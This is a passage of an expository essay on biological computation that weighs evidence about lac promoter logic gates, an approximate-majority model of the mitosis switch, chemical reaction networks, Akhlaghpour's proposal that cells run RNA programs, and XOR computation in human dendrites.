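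These percentages probably make the strains look less like AND gates than they are. The cells grew on glucose and could presumably still make their own cAMP, and the scores seem to compare logarithms of brightness, which magnifies weak responses. These factors are less able to explain the differences between strains. When Phillips and colleagues moved the *lac* genes of several isolates into one common strain, the response depended partly on the rest of the cell's genes. The function that the *lac* gate computes therefore varies among *E. coli* strains.

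### Gates that engineers built

The same kind of parts can make reliable gates when designed for the purpose. *Performance Prediction of Fundamental Transcriptional Programs* (Milner, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes AND gates based on blocking proteins modelled on LacI. Two different blocking proteins bind the same stretch of DNA, and each releases it only when its own chemical is present, so the promoter is free only when both chemicals are present.

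The researchers tested 80 combinations of a blocker and a binding site one at a time, and 73 worked. From these measurements, they predicted which pairs would make AND gates. They then built all 133 predicted gates, and every one worked. The predicted brightness was within a factor of two of the measured value in about 88% of cases. This is strong evidence of capacity, because they fixed the decoding beforehand and it held for gates nobody had tried.

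Much of this success comes from how Milner and colleagues defined the inputs. They counted an input as 1 when the cell had as much of the chemical as it could respond to, and as 0 when it had none. They left out intermediate levels because a gate cannot hold a steady output at those levels. An engineer can keep the inputs at the extremes, but a bacterium in a gut has to respond to whatever sugar reaches it. The gates also produced a glow rather than a chemical that could switch another gate, so the tests did not show whether these gates have the noise margins that long chains of transistor gates rely on.

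The natural promoter is non-constructed in Wolpert and Korbel's sense, so nobody chose which level of cAMP counts as 1. The promoter can look more like an AND gate or more like an OR gate depending on the cut-off an investigator picks, as with Shagrir's three-level device.

### A vote among molecules

A switch that controls cell division is perhaps the best candidate for a natural process that matches a known algorithm. The algorithm is approximate majority, which the computer scientists Dana Angluin, James Aspnes and David Eisenstat analysed. It brings a population of simple agents to agree on whichever of two states, X or Y, most of them held at the start. Agents can also be undecided (B), and they meet in random pairs. When an X meets a Y, one of the two, chosen at random, becomes a B. When a B meets an X or a Y, it takes that state. Other meetings change nothing.

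With five molecules, three of them X, a run might go like this:

| Meeting | X | Y | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| X meets Y, and the Y becomes undecided | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| X meets B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| X meets Y, and the Y becomes undecided | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| X meets B | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first meeting could just as easily have turned the X into a B, leaving two X and two Y with even chances of winning. But once a Y has become undecided, it is three times as likely to meet an X as to meet the one remaining Y, so a small lead tends to grow. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, X wins with probability 11/16 (about 69%) from a 3–2 start and 15/16 from a 4–1 start. In a large population, a side that leads by even a few percent is almost certain to win, and the number of meetings needed grows only slightly faster than the number of molecules.

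Luca Cardelli and Attila Csikász-Nagy proposed in 2012 that the switch into mitosis, the stage at which a cell separates its chromosomes, works in much the same way. They and two colleagues review the evidence in *Efficient Switches in Biology and Computer Science* (Cardelli, Hernansaiz-Ballesteros and colleagues, 2017). An enzyme called Cdk drives the cell into mitosis. Active Cdk switches on Cdc25, a protein that activates more Cdk, and switches off Wee1, a protein that inactivates Cdk. Active Cdk therefore increases its own amount, as X does, but it does so through Cdc25 and Wee1 rather than directly.

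In simulations this basic network came close to the algorithm but didn't match it. Cdk switched too slowly and never became fully active, because enzymes called phosphatases kept reversing its effects at a constant rate. Real cells have another loop, in which Cdk disables the phosphatases through a protein called Greatwall. Cardelli's *Morphisms of reaction networks that couple structure to function* (2014) shows mathematically that the network with this loop can follow the algorithm's average course exactly. In the decoding given in *Computing with biological switches and clocks*, active Cdk, active Cdc25, inactive Wee1 and inactive phosphatase all count as X, the opposite forms count as Y, and the intermediate forms count as B.

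Some evidence from cells fits this picture. Other researchers found that frog and starfish eggs need Greatwall to switch completely into mitosis. *Two Bistable Switches Govern M Phase Entry* (Mochida, Rata and colleagues, 2016) describes two switches with two stable states each, one involving Cdk and the other Greatwall and a phosphatase. *Two Interlinked Bistable Switches Govern Mitotic Control in Mammalian Cells* (Rata, Suarez Peredo Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) extends the finding to mammals. These results support the feedback loops but not approximate majority specifically, because many networks with several such loops switch abruptly and stay switched.

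The mathematical match is also limited. It requires reaction rates that balance one another, and Cardelli and colleagues accept that it will never be exact with realistic rates. It also applies only when all four proteins start in matching states, whereas Dehghani's equation has to hold from every starting state in the relevant range. Even then, the two networks match only on average, and their random fluctuations differ. *Noise Reduction in Complex Biological Switches* (Cardelli, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues, 2016) investigated this difference as a possible advantage of the more complicated networks.

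A more basic doubt is whether the cell computes a majority at all. Before mitosis most Cdk is inactive, so under the plain majority algorithm the inactive form would win and the cell would never divide. The cell divides because it builds up cyclin, the partner protein that Cdk needs, until the active form prevails. The switch therefore responds to a rising signal rather than to how many molecules started in each form.

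An experiment could settle whether the switch can compute a majority. Researchers would mix active and inactive forms in known proportions, hold the outside signals constant, and record which form took over. If the switch works like the algorithm, the form that starts in the majority should nearly always take over, with errors only near an even split, and the time to settle should vary with the proportions as it does in the algorithm. If active Cdk took over from a starting share of 30%, the switch would still be digital but would be computing something else. In 2017, Cardelli and colleagues wrote that experiments had mostly varied the incoming signal or disturbed a settled switch, and they proposed testing how the outcome depends on the starting state.

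Showing that cells perform the computation would also require finding mixed starting states in cells' ordinary activity. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that newly assembled protein complexes may begin in such states. It would be easiest to show that the cell uses the result, since whether it divides depends on which side wins.

Another system matches the structure of approximate majority more closely. DNA is wound around spools of protein, and cells mark the spools with chemical tags that affect which genes are active. In one model, a spool can carry either of two opposing tags or none, and tagged spools attract enzymes that convert nearby spools to the same state. The model has the same three states and four conversions as approximate majority, with no intermediaries, but the match is to a model of the spools, not to direct observations of them.

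### Counting with molecules

Approximate majority is an example of a chemical reaction network, a fixed list of reactions among a few kinds of molecule in a well-stirred liquid. Such networks can do arithmetic. The reaction X + Y → Z computes the smaller of two numbers, since five Xs and three Ys yield three Zs. The pair of reactions X → Z and Y → Z adds the two numbers.

*Synthesizing and tuning chemical reaction networks with specified behaviours* (2015) cites proofs that chemical reaction networks that never make an error compute exactly the semilinear functions. Roughly, these are functions made of a finite number of straight-line pieces, where the piece that applies can depend on the remainder when an input is divided by a fixed number. Such networks can double a number but cannot multiply two numbers together.

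Allowing mistakes makes networks universal, as the tutorial *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (2018) explains. The proof imitates a counter machine, a device that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and check whether a counter is empty. Such machines can simulate any Turing machine. The number of *c* molecules serves as a counter, and a single molecule *q* marks the current instruction. Two reactions carry out "subtract one if you can, and otherwise go elsewhere":

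*q* + *c* → *q*′

*q* → *q*″

The second reaction should happen only when no *c* is left, but nothing in it detects the absence of *c*. If it happens too early, the machine follows the wrong branch. Making the second reaction very slow ensures that *q* will almost always meet a *c* first if there is one. Even if the right reaction is 1,000 times as likely with a single *c* left, the machine will probably make a mistake within about 700 such checks. To limit the total chance of error however long it runs, the machine has to make later checks slower still. If the chance of error halves with each check, for example, the total is never more than twice the chance on the first check. *Timing in chemical reaction networks* (2013) notes that universal computation is possible with an arbitrarily small chance of error over all time.

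Luchsinger and Doty (2023) state in *Optimal Information Encoding in Chemical Reaction Networks* that networks of this kind are universal only if they may make errors and use unlimited numbers of molecules. The second condition is severe in a cell. A counter holding a 100-digit binary number may need about 10<sup>30</sup> molecules. *E. coli* has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, enough for about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> water molecules. Even if every one of them were a counting molecule, the cell could count only to a 35-digit binary number.

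Inhibition provides another way to check for zero. *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal* (2024) concerns networks in which one substance can block a reaction between others. If *c* blocks the reaction *q* → *q*″, the machine takes that branch only when *c* is absent, regardless of the reaction rates. This requires even the smallest trace of *c* to stop the reaction completely, whereas LacI reduces the *lac* promoter's activity more than a thousandfold but not to zero.

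This last result treats amounts as continuous concentrations instead of counts. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) states that continuous networks can also be universal without inhibition. It adds that the simulated machine's memory then corresponds to how precisely the quantities must be maintained, which is the same difficulty that defeats the fluid computers. All these proofs assume that a designer can choose the reactions, and none shows that the reactions in any natural cell form such a network.

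### Cells as analog computers

If natural cells make poor logic gates, they may be better described as analog computers, as Frank Delvigne, Alex Fedorec and Daniel Garza argue in the biological section of Ulmann and colleagues' overview. Cells store information in continuous quantities, such as concentrations and signal durations, and simple chemistry performs arithmetic on them. When two genes make the same protein, their production rates add. The rate at which two kinds of molecule bind is proportional to the product of their concentrations.

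The *lac* promoter fits this description quite well. If CRP and LacI acted independently, their effects on its activity would multiply. When inputs are only 0 or 1, multiplication is the same as AND, because the product is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A promoter that multiplies would therefore look like an AND gate to someone who tested only the extremes. But the *lac* promoter multiplies only approximately. In Kuhlman and colleagues' modified strain, independent effects would give an activity of about 170 with both chemicals present, and the measured activity was about 1,100. They attribute the difference to CRP bending the DNA, which helps LacI form its loop and so strengthens the repression that IPTG removes.

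The general claim is weaker than this example. Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza say that biological computation occurs when a living system uses inputs such as temperature or pressure to produce outputs such as growth, movement or death. On that definition, a bacterium's death in boiling water may count as computation. The word "uses" might exclude this case, but their formula requires only that the probabilities of the outputs depend on the inputs and the system's internal state. The overview's introduction also requires physical quantities that represent something and a mechanism that manipulates them. The level of cAMP plausibly meets that standard, since it falls when glucose is plentiful and the cell responds accordingly.

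Their example of swimming bacteria meets it too. A bacterium swims in straight runs separated by random turns, and lengthens its runs when conditions are improving. Its path therefore depends on a graded comparison of present and recent conditions, and the cell uses the result to reach better surroundings.

Not everything in a cell is analog. The sequence of its DNA is digital, and the switch into mitosis turns a gradual signal into an all-or-none change. To decide whether a particular quantity is analog, one can alter it slightly in the middle of its range and see whether later behaviour changes. For the *lac* genes, an earlier evolution experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe suggests that the answer depends on the bacteria's environment. Most populations that received glucose and lactose on alternate days evolved to keep the genes on all the time, while populations that received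 both sugars together evolved a graded response.

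## The proposal that cells run programs in RNA

The *lac* promoter and the switch into mitosis each compute one fixed function of the chemicals around them. In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, the neuroscientist Akhlaghpour proposed that cells also contain a universal computer whose programs and data are RNA molecules. Nobody has observed such a computer. His theory is the most explicit attempt to infer that life uses universal computation from the fact that its chemistry could support it.

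Akhlaghpour argues from three premises that life has probably evolved a universal computer, or even began with one. The first is that universal computation is easy to reach, since people have repeatedly found it by accident in systems with very few rules, such as Rule 110. The second is that it would help organisms, because guiding behaviour and building an embryo are computational problems. The third is that RNA could carry it out with little more than cutting and joining, which cells already do. These premises do not prove the conclusion, because evolution has not produced everything that is possible and useful. Its likelihood depends on how easy such a computer would be to evolve and how useful it would be.

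### Memory that can grow

A universal machine's description must not limit how much memory the machine can use. A program that checks brackets is the same length whether it receives ten brackets or ten million, and it uses more memory as needed.

Logic gates do not meet this condition. *Structurally reconfigurable designer RNA structures for nanomachines*, a review of engineered RNA devices, describes an AND circuit with four inputs built from RNA switches. The circuit responds to 16 combinations of inputs, and adding a fifth input requires another part. According to the review, these circuits are also hard to enlarge because engineers have only a limited number of switches that work together without interfering with each other.

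A fixed network of genes can do more than a logic gate because its state can record something about the past. But a network of ten genes that are each on or off has only 1,024 states, and like any finite automaton, it cannot check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting. Concentrations could in theory hold more information in their exact values, but the known designs that compute universally this way lack structural stability. Akhlaghpour makes the same objection to networks with a fixed number of neurons.

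RNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and U, and a cell can lengthen it. Adding five letters multiplies the number of possible messages by 1,024. To store as much extra information in a concentration, a cell would have to control it about a thousand times more precisely. Akhlaghpour accepts that other systems could also meet the condition, such as a network that grows new units while it computes, but he considers RNA and DNA the most promising place to look.

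Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, sets a stricter condition. A universal system must keep updating its state and be able to look up any earlier state reliably. By this standard, a cell's threshold signals and the chemical tags on its DNA provide only partial memory.

A universal computer needs memory that can grow, but such memory is not enough. Garrison mentions that some microbes keep a chronological record of viral infections in their DNA. This record can get longer, but it becomes part of a universal computer only if something rewrites it by suitable rules.

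### Computing by rewriting

Akhlaghpour takes his rules from combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel published in 1924 and Haskell Curry later reinvented. An expression in this system is a string of letters and brackets. Each capital letter is a rule for rewriting the terms that follow it, where a term is either a single letter or a bracketed group. Two rules are enough for universal computation:

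K*xy* → *x*

S*xyz* → *xz*(*yz*)

K keeps the first term after it and deletes the second. S takes three terms and puts a copy of the third after each of the first two. Running a program means applying the leftmost rule repeatedly until no rule applies.

| Expression | What happens next |
|---|---|
| SKK*x* | S acts on the terms K, K and *x* |
| K*x*(K*x*) | K keeps *x* and deletes the group (K*x*) |
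| *x* | Nothing is left to apply |

SKK therefore gives back whatever follows it, and logicians abbreviate it as I. The same rules can also express a choice. If K stands for "true" and KI for "false", then *pab* means "if *p*, choose *a*, otherwise choose *b*". When *p* is K, K*ab* becomes *a*, and when *p* is KI, KI*ab* becomes I*b* and then *b*.

Applying a rule can also make an expression longer. If the third term after S is 100 letters long, the S rule adds 99 letters. Some expressions never finish. For example, a third rule, W*xy* → *xyy*, turns WWW back into WWW, so it can be applied forever.

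Akhlaghpour proves that any universal set of such rules must be able to delete terms, reorder them, copy them and add brackets. None of these abilities can replace another. For example, without copying, the number of letters can never increase. A cell that computes this way needs enzymes, or other molecules that act like them, to carry out all four operations.

### Brackets made by folding

An enzyme that applies K to an expression whose second term is a long bracketed group must delete the whole group. To do this, it must find the group's closing bracket, which may lie beyond many other brackets. Finding that bracket by counting requires a counter with no upper limit, and Akhlaghpour could not think of a plausible enzyme with one.

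His solution uses RNA folding, in which A pairs with U and G pairs with C. If one stretch of a strand is GGACUC and a later stretch is GAGUCC, the strand can fold back so that they pair and form a stem, with the letters between them in a loop. The first stretch serves as an opening bracket and the second as a closing one. Folding brings matching brackets side by side however long the loop is, so an enzyme can cut at the base of the stem and remove the whole bracketed group without reading it.

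In the model, each enzyme recognises the short sequence that stands for its own rule, then cuts and rejoins the strand at fixed places nearby. The enzymes need no coordination because, by a theorem of Alonzo Church and Barkley Rosser, an expression cannot reach two different final results. Cells already perform similar operations when they splice RNA. They remove segments and join the ends, and they sometimes join segments out of the usual order.

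Copying is harder, because humans and many other species lack the usual enzymes for making RNA directly from RNA. Akhlaghpour therefore designed a version without copying, in which the cell keeps making fresh strands from DNA. Each strand has an address and can be inserted into any strand that contains a matching sequence. A strand can also contain a sequence that matches its own address, which lets a program repeat a step.

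He worked out a program of this kind that adds two whole numbers of any size. It uses two kinds of RNA strand, 2,518 and 202 letters long. To add 6 and 2, the cell would have to make at least four of the long strands and five of the short ones, which is more than 11,000 letters of RNA.

The model's main weakness is that the same RNA can fold in different ways. An estimated 20–50% of messenger RNAs, which carry instructions for proteins, can do this. The bracket code adds its own ambiguity. If every pair of brackets uses the same two sequences, the first closing bracket in (*x*)*y*(*z*) can pair with the second opening bracket while the outermost two pair with each other, which turns the expression into (*x*(*y*)*z*). Akhlaghpour suggests that proteins could hold each stem in place once it forms, and that cells could reserve strongly pairing sequences for brackets. Either might work, but each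 is one more thing biologists would have to find.

### Designing a computer and discovering one

Other researchers had already designed computers made of RNA or DNA. According to Akhlaghpour, Charles Bennett noticed in the 1970s how much these molecules resemble Turing's tape, and later published a blueprint for a molecular Turing machine. Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) discusses the making of messenger RNA as a physical example of a computation that can run backwards. Bennett's 1982 review described the enzymes that copy DNA, make RNA from it and build proteins as nature's closest approach to a computer driven by random molecular motion.

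In *An Ansatz for computational undecidability in RNA automata* (2020), Svahn and Prokopenko designed a series of RNA machines using only enzymes that cut or join. The simplest is a finite automaton. The most powerful have two stacks, which are piles of symbols where a machine can remove only the top symbol. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the machine's position and the other holding those to the right. To move along the tape, the machine takes a symbol from one stack and puts it on the other.

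In 2025, Cho, Fazekas and colleagues studied how to make RNA simulate a finite automaton by splicing the strand while it is still forming, and proved that finding the smallest suitable DNA template is computationally intractable. *Chromatin Computation* (2012) makes a similar case for chromatin, the combination of DNA and protein in a cell's nucleus.

Akhlaghpour calls the earlier work on universal molecular computers "design-oriented, not discovery-oriented". Its designers could choose any parts that would work, whether or not those parts exist in cells. He doubts that cells contain a molecular Turing machine, because it would need enzymes that operate in a far more elaborate way than the ribosome, the large structure that builds proteins. Biologists would probably have seen such enzymes, but they might have missed small, separate ones.

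This explains why the lack of evidence has not refuted the theory, but it is not evidence for the theory. By Akhlaghpour's own distinction, his model is still a design. The proof shows that a cell with the right enzymes and programs would have the capacity for universal computation, but no known cell has them.

### Is universality easy to evolve?

Middlebrooks (2024) interviewed Akhlaghpour for a neuroscience podcast episode, *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation*. Akhlaghpour argued that if evolution could produce an eye, with its lens and aperture, it should also have produced universal computation, which he thinks is much easier to build. He acknowledged that this argument rested on intuition.

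Rules that are short on paper may not be easy to evolve. The rule for K takes a few symbols to write, but an enzyme that applies it has to recognise a sequence, pick out the next two terms and cut in the right places. The usual examples of simple universal systems are also a biased sample. People remember Rule 110 and the Game of Life because they turned out to be universal, so these examples do not show how many equally simple systems are not universal.

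Each stage in the evolution of such a system must also survive. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal even without a lens. A set of RNA enzymes is not universal until it covers deletion, reordering, copying and brackets (or a substitute such as addresses), so the earlier enzymes would have needed other uses. This is possible, since splicing has other uses. Even a complete set would give no advantage without a useful program.

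*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in which random programs interacted until some copied themselves, although nobody had set copying as a goal. This suggests that programs can arise without being designed, but the researchers supplied the interpreter that ran them. In Akhlaghpour's theory, the enzymes are the interpreter, and evolution has to produce them.

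Noronha suggests another way universality could arise. The three simple rules that together imitate Rule 110 resemble duplicated genes, because two of them can be read as copies of the third that have each lost a different part. Noronha links this to constructive neutral evolution, the idea that complexity often arises because it is easy to reach, whether or not it helps. Universality that arose this way would not need to be useful at first. The comparison gives Akhlaghpour only limited support, because the rules imitate Rule 110 only in a particular repeating order, and specifying the mixture takes more information than specifying Rule 110.

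### Cost, speed and error

Akhlaghpour sees no reason why a universal computer should generally require more resources or be harder to maintain than a weaker one. He points out that microprocessors have replaced analog parts even in devices that do not strictly need them. But microprocessors are cheap largely because factories make them in huge numbers and programmers can reuse old code. A cell might gain something similar by using one set of enzymes for many programs, but each run would still use resources.

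Akhlaghpour's example program for addition might run very slowly. It takes on the order of 10,000 cuts and joins. The spliceosome, which splices RNA in many organisms, takes about 30 seconds to make two cuts and one join. At that rate, 10,000 operations in sequence would take about 28 hours. The average half-life of RNA is around seven hours, so only about one strand in sixteen would last that long. Many operations could take place at once, which would shorten the time. Akhlaghpour accepts that thinking would require either more efficient programs or much faster enzymes.

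The chemical reactions X → Z and Y → Z can add 6 and 2 in eight steps, which may all happen at the same time. But adding two numbers near a million this way takes about two million molecules, while the RNA program's work grows only with the number of digits. A general-purpose machine would therefore be most useful to a cell that had to handle long, exact strings of information. Akhlaghpour has not identified a task in any cell that requires this.

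Errors are a further problem. If any mistake spoils the answer and each operation succeeds 99.99% of the time, a run of 10,000 operations would succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per operation, only about one run in 22,000 would succeed. Akhlaghpour proposes running many copies and taking the most common result. This could work well in the first case, because the wrong answers would probably differ from one another, but in the second case the cell would need an enormous number of copies.

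Special-purpose systems may also be easier for evolution to improve. Changing a few letters of the *lac* promoter can shift its response partway from AND towards OR. Swapping one letter of a program, such as K for S, can change its output completely or stop it from finishing.

### RNA with no known function

Human cells copy most of their DNA into RNA, but only about 1.74% of the genome ends up in finished messenger RNA, and more than half of that does not code for protein. Akhlaghpour proposes that the non-coding RNA and DNA contain the computer's programs and data.

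Biologists disagree about how much of this material has a function. Those who consider most of it "junk" estimate that at most 15% of the genome can be functional, and regard RNA made from the rest as noise. They rely partly on conservation, evolution's tendency to preserve useful sequences. Their opponents, including the geneticist John Mattick, reply that a sequence can be useful without being conserved. They point out that many non-coding RNAs appear only in particular cell types, and that more than 70% of the DNA sites associated with traits and diseases lie outside the coding sequences.

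Even if Mattick is right, this lends the theory little support, because non-coding RNA can have a function without being a program. For example, it can help control nearby genes. The complex shapes that RNA folds into are also weak evidence, because Akhlaghpour notes that random sequences fold into complex shapes too, and these resemble natural ones in some respects.

Cells could still run RNA programs if the other side is right and only 15% of the genome is functional. The two strands for addition total 2,720 letters. In a genome of three billion letters, that 15% has room for more than 100,000 programs of that size, even without the DNA that codes for proteins. The dispute over junk DNA therefore cannot settle whether cells run programs.

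### What would confirm or undermine the theory

Akhlaghpour predicts that cells contain RNA strands that differ radically from the DNA they came from, and that these changes affect behaviour or development. Some strands should grow longer as the computation proceeds. Researchers have reported RNAs with repeated segments, shuffled segments or parts of two different molecules, but some of these reports are controversial. Software for analysing RNA usually discards sequences that do not match the genome, so an easy first test would be to search the discarded data for cuts and joins at fixed distances from a recurring short sequence.

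If such a pattern appeared, researchers could look for the enzyme responsible and give it an artificial strand. A strand that encodes SKK*x* should turn into K*x*(K*x*) and then into *x*. Blocking the enzyme for K should make K*x*(K*x*) build up. To support universality, and not just an unusual kind of editing, researchers would also have to find all the necessary operations and show that they work together on strands of different lengths.

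Evidence of use would have to come from an experiment like the injection of artificial templates into *Oxytricha*, which altered the information but not the enzymes. Researchers could rewrite a program, for example by changing K to KI so that it chose *b* instead of *a*, and then check whether the cell changed as predicted. Akhlaghpour similarly asks for new changes to RNA sequences that have predictable effects on an animal's behaviour or development.

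He also says the theory would fail if researchers could delete most non-coding DNA, or replace it with random sequences, without completely disrupting cognition, development and cell function. This test is stricter than the theory needs, since a genome that was mostly junk could still contain a few working programs. He adds that if the RNA theory proved false, biologists should look for life's universal computer elsewhere. Experiments can therefore test the RNA proposal, but the general claim that life has such a computer could survive any number of failed proposals.

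From 2024 to 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct experimental test of the theory or a detailed criticism of it. Ashford and colleagues mention the idea as a capacity of RNA but do not test it. In the 2024 interview, Akhlaghpour called the enzymes "completely hypothetical" and said that the model was bound to be wrong in its details. He told Middlebrooks that he did not expect anyone, himself included, to believe the theory without evidence, but that it takes less evidence to justify investigating a theory than believing it.

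## Neurons and the all-or-none impulse

Akhlaghpour looks for the brain's computing in RNA, inside each cell, while most other researchers look for it in the electrical signals that nerve cells, or neurons, send one another. The best-known signal is the nerve impulse, also called an action potential or spike. It occurs either at full size or not at all, so early theorists compared it to a binary digit.

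A typical neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends impulses from its cell body down a long fibre called an axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and let in sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Other channels then bring the voltage back down, and the impulse is over in a millisecond or two. Each stretch of axon sets off the next, so the impulse reaches the far end without fading, much as a chain of logic gates restores a voltage at each step. There the axon releases a chemical transmitter at a synapse, the junction with another neuron, and the transmitter raises or lowers that neuron's voltage.

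### McCulloch and Pitts's neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reduced this process to a rule. Their neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock that all the neurons share. In the notation that later became standard, each input *x* is 1 or 0 and has a weight *w*, and the neuron fires if

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ θ

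where θ is the threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, the threshold alone decides which gate the neuron is:

| Active inputs | Weighted sum | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) | What XOR requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| One | 1 | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Both | 2 | Fires | Fires | Silent |

No choice of weights and threshold makes the neuron compute XOR. The neuron must stay silent when neither input is active, so θ has to be greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight has to be at least θ. The two weights then sum to at least 2θ, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires when both inputs are active, but XOR requires it to stay silent in that case.

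Three such neurons can do it. The first computes OR and the second AND. The third has a threshold of 1 and receives the OR result with weight 1 and the AND result with weight −1, so it fires when exactly one of the two original inputs is active. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite* recounts that early artificial networks called perceptrons had the same limitation, which only networks with more layers overcame.

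Neurons and computer circuits resemble each other partly because engineers borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts. John von Neumann used their notation in a paper that circulated widely among the designers of the first digital computers, and Turing was using it by 1946, according to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*.

Real neurons have no shared clock. An incoming signal raises a neuron's voltage for some milliseconds, and then the effect fades. Two signals that could reach the threshold together may fall short if the second arrives late, so whether both inputs count as active depends on their timing.

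### A dendrite that prefers weak input

McCulloch and Pitts's rule adds up the inputs, so more input never makes a neuron with positive weights less likely to fire. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues described human neurons that break this pattern. They used slices of cortex, the brain's outer layer, that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They put one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its main dendrite, up to several hundred micrometres away, and injected current.

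The dendrites produced spikes of their own. These depended on calcium, since cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, stopped them, but a toxin that blocks sodium channels did not. In one neuron, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

The explanation lies in the height of the dendritic spike, which was greatest at the threshold and shrank as the current increased. Averaged over 12 dendrites, the fitted curve is roughly

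height ∝ *e*<sup>−(*I*/*I*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/0.39</sup>

where *I* is the injected current and *I*<sub>0</sub> is the smallest current that triggers a spike. At 39% above the threshold, the spike has about 37% of its greatest height, and at twice the threshold it has about 8%. For ordinary impulses in the cell body, the number in place of 0.39 was 82, so their height barely changed over the range tested.

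The effect on the neuron's output was less consistent. Dendritic spikes triggered impulses in the cell body in 17 of 37 neurons. The dendrite spiked repeatedly in 12 of these neurons, and a stronger current into the dendrite reduced the cell body's firing in only 4 of those 12.

XOR appears only in the computer model that Gidon and colleagues built next. They simulated one neuron with two groups of 25 synapses, X and Y, on the same part of the dendrite. Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, but the two together exceeded the input strength that produces the largest spike, so the spike was small. If a large spike counts as 1, the simulated dendrite computed XOR. The researchers had programmed the smaller response to stronger input into the model to match their recordings. The simulation shows what that response would produce if the input came through two sets of synapses, which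 they did not test in living tissue.

The result also depends on how strong the inputs are. If X and Y each supply just enough current to reach the threshold, either one alone produces a full spike and both together produce about 8% of one, which is XOR. If each supplied half as much, only the two together would reach the threshold, and the same dendrite would compute AND. In the simulation, switching on 20 inhibitory synapses while X and Y were both active restored the large spike. So the recordings and the model give good though indirect evidence that a human dendrite has the capacity for XOR, provided something keeps its inputs at the right strength.

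### Does a living brain rely on it?

In their review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) write that these dendritic spikes give human neurons abilities like those of a layered network, beyond what the corresponding rat neurons can do. This is also a claim about capacity, because they attribute the XOR result to the model.

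In November 2026 Li, Sun and Zang published *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, which simulates the same dendritic mechanism in three reconstructed human neurons and gives each synapse its own random train of impulses. With both pathways active, the dendrite's voltage stayed too high for the dendrite to spike again, which also silenced the cell body. XOR therefore appeared in the neuron's output as well as in a dendrite. The pattern held in at least 18 of 20 runs under every condition they repeated. It failed when all the synapses fired at the same instant, because the voltage fell back too soon. Li and colleagues say that only experiments on real neurons can show whether the full response occurs under natural input. They describe one of their settings, 40 impulses a second at each synapse, as strong input rather than typical background activity.

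*High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (Gooch, Bluett and colleagues, 2022) reports sodium-dependent dendritic spikes across a wide range of input strengths, in both humans and rats. A dendrite that spikes reliably across a wide range is poorly suited to XOR. The two kinds of spike could exist side by side, and the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* concludes that the question needs more research.

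All these human recordings came from slices, which receive none of the brain's normal input. Matthew Larkum, the senior researcher on the 2020 study, said in an ECN Berlin news item that information was missing about how the dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active".

In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) used voltage-sensitive fluorescent molecules to record from a neuron's cell body and several of its dendrites at once in living mice, in the same layers of cortex that Gidon and colleagues studied. The voltage mostly rose and fell together throughout the dendrites, so there was little sign of branches working separately. Brief local spikes did occur, about three a minute in awake mice, but the researchers never saw one trigger an impulse in the cell body. This counts against dendritic logic in mouse neurons of this type. It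 is weaker evidence about human neurons, because nobody had described such calcium spikes in the cortex of any other mammal when Gidon and colleagues reported them.

Dendrites in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, seem more independent. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a study in which mice explored a virtual environment with water rewards at certain places. When the rewards moved, the dendrites retained information about the old locations. When the whole environment changed, they encoded the new reward sites before the cell body did. The study did not test XOR. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, cautioned that neurons in this region are so densely interconnected that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network.

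Behaviour cannot settle the matter either. An animal that learns to respond to a light or a sound, but not to both together, has solved an XOR problem, but three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons could solve it too. Panayiota Poirazi, one of Gidon's co-authors, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring* (2026) that she knows of no computational problem that enough simple neurons without dendrites could not solve. In her view, dendrites save resources.

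To show that a human dendrite performs XOR, researchers would have to record it in a working brain as its natural inputs arrived separately and together. To show that the result is used, they would also have to change the height of a dendritic spike and find that the neuron's later output, or the behaviour of the cells it signals to, changed accordingly. So far there is no such evidence.

### Are impulses digits?

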